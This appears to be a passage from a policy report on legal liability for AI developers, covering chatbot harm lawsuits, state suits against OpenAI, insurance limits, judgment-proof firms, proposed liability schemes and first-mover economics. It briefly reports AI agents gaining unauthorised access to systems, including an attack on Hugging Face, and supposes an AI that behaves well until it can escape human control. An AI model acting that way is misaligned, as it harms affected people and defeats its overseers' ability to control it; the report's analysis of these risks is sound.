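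American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. When a mother blamed a video game for her son's killing, for example, the court found that the harm came from the game's expressive content. The judge in Garcia's case therefore treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. Garcia's complaints about the design were that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent material.

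Ulmer and colleagues see this ruling and a similar one about social media as part of a broader trend, in which courts examine software one feature at a time instead of deciding whether software in general is a product. But the court ruled in Garcia before hearing any evidence, and the parties settled before it could reach the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open and says that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggested that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants false hope.

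The same judge allowed claims to proceed against Google, which had supplied computing services and, according to Garcia, the technology behind the chatbot. A developer that sells its model to other businesses therefore can't assume that only those businesses will be sued. Its own risk of being sued would partly correct the problem in Tsoy's model, where the developer bears none of the cost of accidents at its customers' firms.

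Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still use other defences, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the victim's own fault. In the Raine case, OpenAI blames the user, so the law does little to weaken its defence.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, medically recognised psychological harm or certain losses of property or data does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She still has to prove the defect and the causal link, but a court can presume them in some cases, for instance if the evidence is exceptionally technical and her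 claim is likely to be right. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter for models that even specialists don't understand.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue under ordinary fault rules. It would have made companies disclose evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover harms such as losing a job offer because of a biased algorithm, so people harmed in this way still depend largely on national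 law.

### What companies have paid so far

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. This is the largest known payment by a frontier developer, and it did not concern dangerous behaviour by a model. American copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of financial loss, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion if it had lost at trial.

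The settlement equaled more than three months of Anthropic's revenue at the time, but only about 1 percent of the cash and short-term investments the company held a year later. It is a poor guide to what a safety failure would cost, because the authors could sue as one group for a fixed sum per book, while the families of people who died after talking to a chatbot each have to prove causation.

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and four other families in January 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms. Google could afford to pay, having agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI in 2024 (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares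 Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions both the lawsuits and serious revenue problems, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that damages alone can destroy an AI company.

The Raines' case has not produced a payment or a ruling on whether ChatGPT is defective. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over. The group will probably grow, because Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits in October and expects them to join it.

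A social media verdict gives some idea of what such cases might be worth. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman whose use of Instagram and YouTube as a child had harmed her mental health. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* compared this with the profit of Instagram's owner, Meta, which was about $165 million a day in 2025, enough to cover the whole award in under an hour. But thousands of similar claimants are waiting, and 1,000 awards of that size would come to $6 billion, or 15 percent of a year's revenue for OpenAI at the rate reported in August 2026.

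One verdict is a weak basis for a forecast, since the companies could still win on appeal and juries vary widely. But the verdict does seem to have made going to trial look riskier. YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June, a month before the next case was due in court, according to *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026).

### Lawsuits by American states

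Unlike a family suing over a death, a state can win under consumer protection law by showing that the company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance among the claims. Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful deceptive act, so a court that found 100,000 such acts could impose $1 billion. That is about nine days of OpenAI's revenue, at $40 billion a year.

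On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for immediate restrictions, before the trial. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he wanted OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and warn users of its risks at every login. The approval requirement could cost OpenAI far more than a fine, because OpenAI would lose sales of a delayed model outside Florida too. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

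Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also refer to the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. They want civil penalties, damages, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

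No court has ruled on the states' accusations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman who pointed to parental controls, break reminders and other protections for younger users, and said no system is perfect.

### Whether the lawsuits changed the products

The Raines sued on 26 August 2025 and asked for parental controls, among other things. A week later OpenAI promised to introduce them within a month, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager couldn't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress.

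The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least brought the launch forward, though OpenAI may already have been working on the controls. The suit exposed the company to both damages and bad press, so it is harder to tell which of them it feared. Federal regulators also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, between the promise and the launch.

Character.AI was much slower. Garcia sued in October 2024, and the company added some protections for teenagers in the following months, but it did not announce an end to open-ended chats for under-18s until 29 October 2025. By then it faced more lawsuits and the federal inquiry. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier, and the day before the announcement, US senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Because the company waited a year, the first lawsuit alone was probably not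 enough to make it end the chats.

Lawsuits can also encourage legislation. Seven states introduced bills about AI chatbots in their 2025 sessions, and Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* attributes them to the change in public opinion that followed cases like those against Character.AI. The Center campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in crediting the lawsuits, but its explanation is plausible. Attorneys general can also apply pressure without suing. In December 2025, 42 of them demanded better safeguards from AI companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Their letter came too late to have prompted OpenAI's parental controls or Character.AI's age limit, but it may have influenced later changes.

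OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the suits, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, ten days after the California judge grouped the cases. This is weak evidence that the suits influenced the decision, because developers retire old models anyway and OpenAI had newer ones to offer.

The clearest example comes from social media. In August 2026 Meta agreed to sweeping changes to protect minors on Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). The changes were part of a settlement with state attorneys general, so litigation almost certainly produced them.

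All these changes protect users, mostly young ones, from harms that had already led to lawsuits. Nobody can sue over a dangerous virus before it is released, so a developer deciding whether to prevent its release has to guess the damages, which might be more than it could ever pay.

### Safety research as evidence

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A developer's own safety research can then help the claimant. If a test found that a chatbot encouraged delusions and the company released it anyway, the claimant can show that the harm was foreseeable and ask for punitive damages. Critics of liability argue that companies will therefore do less research, or write less of it down.

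The concern is realistic. Garcia pointed to internal Google reports about the dangers of an earlier chatbot model. The judge ruled that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. Without the reports, Google would have had a better chance of defeating that claim. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states likewise rely on warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers.

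However, ignorance may not protect a developer, because under the Hand test a company that skips a cheap check for a serious danger is careless. National Law Review advises companies to document safety reviews and risk assessments because these records will be their "first line of defense". Without them, a developer would have trouble proving that it took reasonable care or, in California, that its design was worth the risk.

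American courts also generally refuse to accept a safety improvement made after an accident as proof that the earlier product was defective, so a company can fix a fault without admitting to it. This protection doesn't cover research done before the accident. Strict liability would reduce the problem further, because the company would have to pay whether or not it knew of the danger. Knowledge could still increase punitive damages, though.

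The objection is therefore strongest for research that finds a danger the company doesn't intend to fix. A developer that tests its models and acts on the results has good evidence that it took care. A developer that expects to release on schedule whatever the tests find would be safer in court if it didn't know about the danger, unless the court punishes it for failing to test. Legal requirements to test would remove much of the temptation to avoid testing.

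Plaintiffs can also cite a developer's published safety principles against it in court. Wan's parents rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. Under the rulebook, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. According to The Decoder, Uthmeier alleges in his complaint that the company promised 20 percent and devoted only 1 to 2 percent.

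If courts accept these arguments, publishing a voluntary principle makes it more expensive to break. That gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. A claimant would find it much harder to show that a company broke its word if it wrote only that it "takes safety seriously" than if it named a test, a threshold and a date.

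## Disasters too large for a company or its insurers to pay for

A court can order a company to pay any amount, but it can't collect more than the company owns. A company that can't pay the damages it could owe is judgment-proof, and the threat of the unpayable part does nothing to make it more careful. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a disaster would do harm *H* and the company is worth *A*, its expected liability is

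*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

where *p* is the probability of the disaster and min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Once *H* is larger than *A*, a disaster ten times as bad costs the company no more.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites two past disasters for scale. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, nearly $132 billion, would just cover the damage from Katrina. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a sixteenth of the pandemic's cost, and a company worth $2 trillion, a value Anthropic briefly passed on its first day of trading, could pay at most an eighth.

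In practice victims would get much less. A developer's market value comes mostly from the profits investors expect in the future, and they would expect little profit from a company that had just caused a pandemic. Victims would also have to share what remained with other creditors, such as landlords and chip suppliers.

Suppose a $500 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $16 trillion disaster from three in 10,000 to two in 10,000. It prevents an expected $1.6 billion of harm, so reasonable care requires it under the Hand test. But under strict liability, it saves a company worth $1 trillion an expected $100 million. Negligence gives the company a stronger incentive, as Shavell showed, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The safeguard then removes the company's entire three-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. That is worth $300 million to the company, which is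 still less than the safeguard costs.

### Harm that no court would charge to the company

Much of the $16 trillion would never become a legal debt. Almost half of that estimate, by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020), is lost output. American courts usually refuse to compensate people for lost income unless they were injured or their property was damaged, so a restaurant owner who closed during a lockdown could rarely recover that income from whoever released the virus.

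Victims would still have to prove causation. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, investigators might never identify him, or might learn that he had also used textbooks and two other companies' models. The developer would argue that he could have succeeded without its help, and nobody could test that claim by repeating the attack.

Delay weakens the threat of liability further. A company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year treats a dollar of damages due in ten years as 39 cents today, and the managers who approved the release may have left by then. Victims who have no contract with the company can't ask for a lower price or a stronger guarantee beforehand, as business customers can. The company's concern for its reputation probably won't protect them much either, so their protection has to come mostly from liability.

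If AI caused human extinction, no court would be left to award damages, so the risk of extinction adds nothing to a company's expected damages, however likely it is. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent, though such estimates are little more than guesses. The company's owners would die too, which gives them a powerful personal reason for caution that doesn't come from the law.

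### How insurance could reward safety

An insurer that covers accidents has a reason to estimate how likely they are. It can inspect companies, charge the careful ones less, and refuse to cover the least careful. A developer that took precautions would then pay lower premiums every year, whether or not an accident ever happened.

*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) cites insurance against cyberattacks in the 2010s as a case where insurance improved safety practices. Insurers struggled to assess the risk, and as a result, standard precautions such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) spread. Riedenstein suggests that AI could follow the same path if developers revealed more about their training data and systems.

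So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid covering AI. Riedenstein reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they may also put some pressure on developers. An airline that can't insure against its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to demand a more reliable model, or a promise that the developer will pay for the mistakes.

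Developers can't buy much cover either. OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. This is about 0.002 percent of the cost of the pandemic. The company was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money, here some of its roughly $60 billion of investor funds. Self-insurance may help it survive a run of lawsuits, but it doesn't involve an outside insurer who checks the company's precautions and charges more if they are poor.

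CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors that even the insurance industry "in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company has an interest in explaining why it is underinsured, but the industry's finances support its claim. American property and casualty insurers together have a little over $1 trillion of capital, which must also cover claims from hurricanes and car crashes.

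Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly independent. One house fire rarely spreads to thousands of other houses, so an insurer can predict next year's total claims fairly well. If thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one fault can produce thousands of claims on the same day. No insurer has decades of records to estimate how often that happens, and the models change every few months.

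A few companies sell insurance for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and arranges insurance for agents that pass the standard's tests. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 in February 2026. Such policies give a company a direct commercial reason to fix data leaks and false answers, but they are much too small to affect a decision about pandemic risk.

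Larger policies might not sell even if insurers offered them. A company worth $1 trillion would never have to pay more than that towards a $16 trillion loss, so it gains nothing by insuring itself against the rest. According to Shavell, a judgment-proof company buys too little insurance as well as taking too little care.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should make companies pay some of the damages before such a disaster happens. If an AI system caused harm that the company could pay for, but in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would award punitive damages reflecting the larger harm that the company risked.

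Let *p*<sub>c</sub> be the chance of the catastrophe and *p*<sub>n</sub> the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful suit. To make up for the part of the harm that the company could never pay, the punitive award, *D*, has to be

*D* = *p*<sub>c</sub> × (*H* − *A*) / *p*<sub>n</sub>

If a catastrophe would cause $16 trillion in damage, the company is worth $1 trillion, and the chance of the catastrophe is one in 10,000 and that of the near miss one in 100, then *D* is $150 billion. The company could probably pay that, and the prospect of having to would make it far more careful. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, *D* would be $1.5 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again.

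A jury would have to estimate both probabilities, which specialists can't do reliably. The award might also be unconstitutional. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be acceptable. An award of $150 billion for an incident that did $5 million of harm would be 30,000 times as large as the harm. Weil has a partial answer, because in 1993 the Court allowed punitive damages to be compared with the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement he would drop.

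Penalties this large would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, and some catastrophes may happen without any. A terrorist might need only one attempt, and an AI system that meant to escape human control might behave well until it could succeed. Weil's proposal would work best for dangers that cause smaller accidents first, such as hacking by AI agents.

### Compulsory insurance and liability shared with rivals

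Drivers in most places must have insurance, partly because many couldn't pay for a serious crash. Weil would require AI developers to buy it too. According to Shavell, compulsory cover makes companies more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take and adjusts the premium to match. If the insurer can't see the precautions, cover can make companies less careful, because their own assets are no longer at stake. AI insurers are closer to the second situation, though compulsory tests and audits would help them assess developers' precautions.

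It would also be hard to set the required amount of insurance. If a government demanded $1 trillion of cover, no insurer would sell it, and the rule would in effect ban frontier models. A requirement limited to what insurers are willing to sell would not cover catastrophes, but it would still help compensate people for ordinary injuries, particularly those caused by small developers that might go bankrupt before paying their victims.

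Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would owe the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurers, in which the surviving companies pay the policyholders of one that fails.

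The developer that causes the disaster can still lose only what it owns, so the extra incentive has to come from its rivals, who would now have a reason to watch it, share safety tools with it and press it to accept audits. Friedman thinks they would do this better than regulators because they understand the technology and can act quickly. American nuclear operators took a similar step after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up a body to inspect each other's plants. But AI developers guard their methods closely, and a rival that spotted a danger might have no power to stop it.

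The formula also needs some measure of a developer's precautions. Computing power, model size and revenue measure only how big the developer is, so a company that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before.

Sharing a loss usually creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay. Friedman's main remedy is to charge rival companies only after the responsible company has run out of money. He adds that judgment-proof companies already take such risks at the public's expense, and that rivals who had to pay would at least try to prevent this. He also admits that bankrupting a developer could be counterproductive, for instance if a less scrupulous company bought its models and hired its staff. The scheme would have no effect if courts rarely held the first company liable, for the reasons of causation and duty described above.

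Agreements between rivals may also break antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition among themselves. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal but suggests an explicit exemption. AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, so companies might want such an exemption. The case is pending, and a federal judge has refused to let SpaceX's AI company separate itself from it, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

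### The nuclear model

The United States combined several of these ideas in the Price-Anderson Act, which it passed in 1957 because private companies wouldn't build nuclear power stations without protection from unlimited claims. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that limit the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more. In a serious accident, operators give up many of their usual legal defences, so victims can claim more easily.

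The American fund for nuclear accidents has been large enough so far. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear power station, led to payments of about $71 million. But the Japanese government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. The American fund would have covered only a small part of that.

The gap between the damage and the money available to pay for it would be even wider for AI. The whole nuclear fund is a thousandth of the cost of the pandemic, and only a handful of frontier developers could share the cost of an AI disaster, compared with more than 90 reactors. If five developers contributed $20 billion each, they could pay for most of the damage from a hurricane like Katrina. David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, warned in October 2026 that the risks from AI are "much larger" than a single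 nuclear meltdown (quoted in Common Dreams, *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*).

A cap on liability can also make developers less careful. A company's expected liability becomes the probability of a disaster multiplied by the smallest of the harm, the company's assets and the cap. For a developer worth $1 trillion, a $20 billion cap would reduce the financial incentive to prevent a pandemic by 98%. Nuclear operators' liability is also capped, but they need a licence, and federal inspectors work at their plants. A country that copied the nuclear compensation fund without the inspectors would compensate some victims faster but do less to deter disasters.

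Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggested that the government insure the largest risks and charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates. Because developers would pay before any disaster, the fee could reflect losses larger than they could ever cover. For a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $16 trillion loss, the fee would be $1.6 billion a year, which a leading developer can afford. The experts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and companies would lobby over the assumptions. Even so, a rough fee that falls when a developer adds safeguards would probably do more for prevention than a precise court judgment too large to collect.

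### The case for limiting liability

Supporters of limits on liability think that fear of lawsuits could do more harm than the accidents. They worry that developers would withhold useful products, and that defending a lawsuit could by itself bankrupt a small company. Damages beyond what a company owns don't deter it, so a cap set above its worth would not reduce safety. Legislators could offer such a cap in return for compulsory insurance.

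A liability shield, which protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions, can also reward precautions. Under a negligence rule, a developer learns only after an accident whether a jury thinks it was careful enough, whereas a shield with clear conditions lets it know in advance which precautions are enough. If compliance costs $50 million and removes $200 million of expected liability, a profit-seeking company will comply.

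Legislators have proposed several bills that would limit developers' liability if they meet certain conditions. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a state-approved private organisation had certified them. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product, provided the developers publish technical information about it. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, goes further. It would shield a frontier developer from liability for a disaster that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports.

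Critics object that a shield is only as good as the standard a company must meet to get it. If the standard only requires publishing a report, a company could easily meet it by truthfully describing weak precautions. Private certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. Even a good standard can become obsolete in months. Once a company has met the standard, it has no further liability to avoid, so victims would bear the losses and *L* in the decision rule is zero for every additional precaution, however cheap.

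The Illinois approach is hard to justify as a way to improve safety. Developers already face too little liability for disasters this large, because they could pay for only part of the harm. A liability shield that required independent tests and excluded catastrophes would be much easier to defend.

### A suit to stop development before the harm

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

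The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They don't have to wait for a catastrophe, and because they are not asking for damages, it doesn't matter how much the companies own. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the community's health, safety or property. Athrappully reports that they also argue the companies violate the state's policies of promoting safe frontier AI and of protecting computers from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs also cite the California law that stops developers from blaming an AI's autonomy.

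Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is the companies' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also lists recent incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face.

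The plaintiffs first have to show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004 the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News. That could be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, which also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, can show its right to sue more easily because it sues on behalf of the state.

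Nuisance is a doubtful basis for the claim. A California appeals court recently refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that school districts had brought against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The non-profits can point to computer intrusions, which are more like a traditional nuisance than harm to children's mental health is. But past intrusions may justify only an order to secure the agents. To get an order stopping all progress, the non-profits would probably have to convince a judge that much worse harm is likely and near, and experts disagree about how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

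The companies can also argue that the decision belongs to legislators. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not forbid them to build stronger models. Courts sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated questions of economic policy. Before the suit, the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

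An order to stop would cost the companies far more than any damages they have paid so far, so even a small chance of one matters. But the threat gives a single developer little reason to be more careful than its rivals, because the plaintiffs want the same order against all five. The lawsuit may also discourage executives from voicing their fears, since the plaintiffs have used frank warnings as evidence.

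Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's request for restrictions on OpenAI's new models was still pending when the non-profits filed the suit. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* pointed out that the filing itself doesn't restrict the companies, and the press has not yet reported a ruling.

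## Estimating what it is worth to release first

The order that the four non-profits want would stop five developers at once, so none of them would fall behind the others. A developer that waits on its own could fall behind its rivals. The profit it gives up by waiting is *W* in the decision rule, and for a leading company this is probably the largest cost of caution. *W* is easy to overestimate, because a customer who buys three months late costs the company far less than one who goes to a rival and stays there.

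### Pioneers and latecomers

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traces a pioneer's advantage to three sources. The pioneer may have a technical lead, because it has had more practice or holds patents. It can take scarce resources, such as the best sites and suppliers, before anyone else wants them. Its customers may stay because switching would take time and money, or because they already know its product works.

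Latecomers also have advantages. They can copy what the pioneer paid to invent, and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may let them enter a market where the pioneer was unbeatable with the old one. The pioneer may also adapt slowly, for instance because a new product would hurt sales of its existing one.

The law also becomes clearer with time. A developer that starts today knows from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement how much using pirated books can cost. It will learn from OpenAI's cases in California whether a chatbot legally counts as a product, without paying for the litigation.

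Researchers have had trouble measuring whether the advantages of moving first outweigh the disadvantages, partly because they disagree about who counts as first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip* reports that the researchers Lieberman and Montgomery found that many early studies counted companies as pioneers even if they entered only after the real pioneer had failed. Studies that leave out failed pioneers overstate how well pioneers do.

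Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to correct this by using reports from the time. In 50 product categories, 47 percent of the pioneers failed, and the pioneers' average market share was only 10 percent. The companies that led the market early in its growth did much better, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

### ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. By 2022 the company had a capable chatbot but had not released it widely. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Google's executives told staff in December that a large company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. The New York Times reported that managers had nevertheless declared a "code red". Google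 then rushed to launch Bard in February.

ChatGPT kept its lead with the public. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini, Bard's successor. Someone who opens an app once a month counts only in the monthly figure, so the real gap was larger than the difference between these numbers. This is the best evidence in AI for a lasting first-mover advantage, but it comes from a market where habit and a famous name matter a lot.

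It is less clear that Google lost much by waiting. Gemini improved enough that Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in December 2025. Alphabet was worth about $1.38 trillion before Bard's error and passed $3 trillion in September 2025. However, Google could promote Gemini through its search engine and phone software, and use advertising revenue to pay for years of research. A start-up that released late would have had a harder time.

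Anthropic was a start-up that released late, launching Claude in March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, close to the $70 billion that unnamed sources gave for OpenAI in September.

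Anthropic fits Golder and Tellis's early leaders better than their pioneers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's position largely to its early focus on business customers, so one could call it a first mover in that market. But even in coding, where Claude sells especially well, GitHub had been selling Copilot, which used an OpenAI model, since 2022. Anthropic entered before the coding market became large and then had a product that many programmers preferred.

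### How long a technical lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, so a three-month delay could use up a model's whole time in the lead. But a company that misses one chance to lead can expect another soon, which makes each lead worth less.

Technical leads are short partly because rivals copy one another. Researchers change employers, and companies publish some of their methods. A rival can also buy access to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that were training on Claude's answers. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion on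 nine months' revenue of $33 billion.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a developer can charge extra for a given level of ability. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with similar test results four months later. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. The lag may be longer in practical work than on tests, because developers can train a model specifically for well-known tests.

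### How readily customers leave

A business that uses a model through a programming interface can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code. Switching is harder once the business has tested its instructions on one model, connected that model to its own records and trained its staff to supervise it.

In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and found that only 11 percent had changed supplier in the past year. Another 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and the rest had changed nothing. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50 to 25 percent since 2023, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 32 percent. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so its market share estimates call for some caution, but they are compatible with the survey. When a market grows this quickly, a supplier can lose half its share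 without losing many customers, because the new spending goes elsewhere.

Many businesses also use several suppliers at once. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, found in 2025 that 37 percent of the 100 large companies it surveyed used at least five models. Such a company can use a different model for its next project without cancelling anything.

Anthropic's prospectus reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Customers who together spent $100 in one year spent about $900 the next, even counting those who left. A developer that loses a customer to a rival may therefore lose much more than that customer's current spending. The rate doesn't show how many customers left, because growth among the rest could offset many departures.

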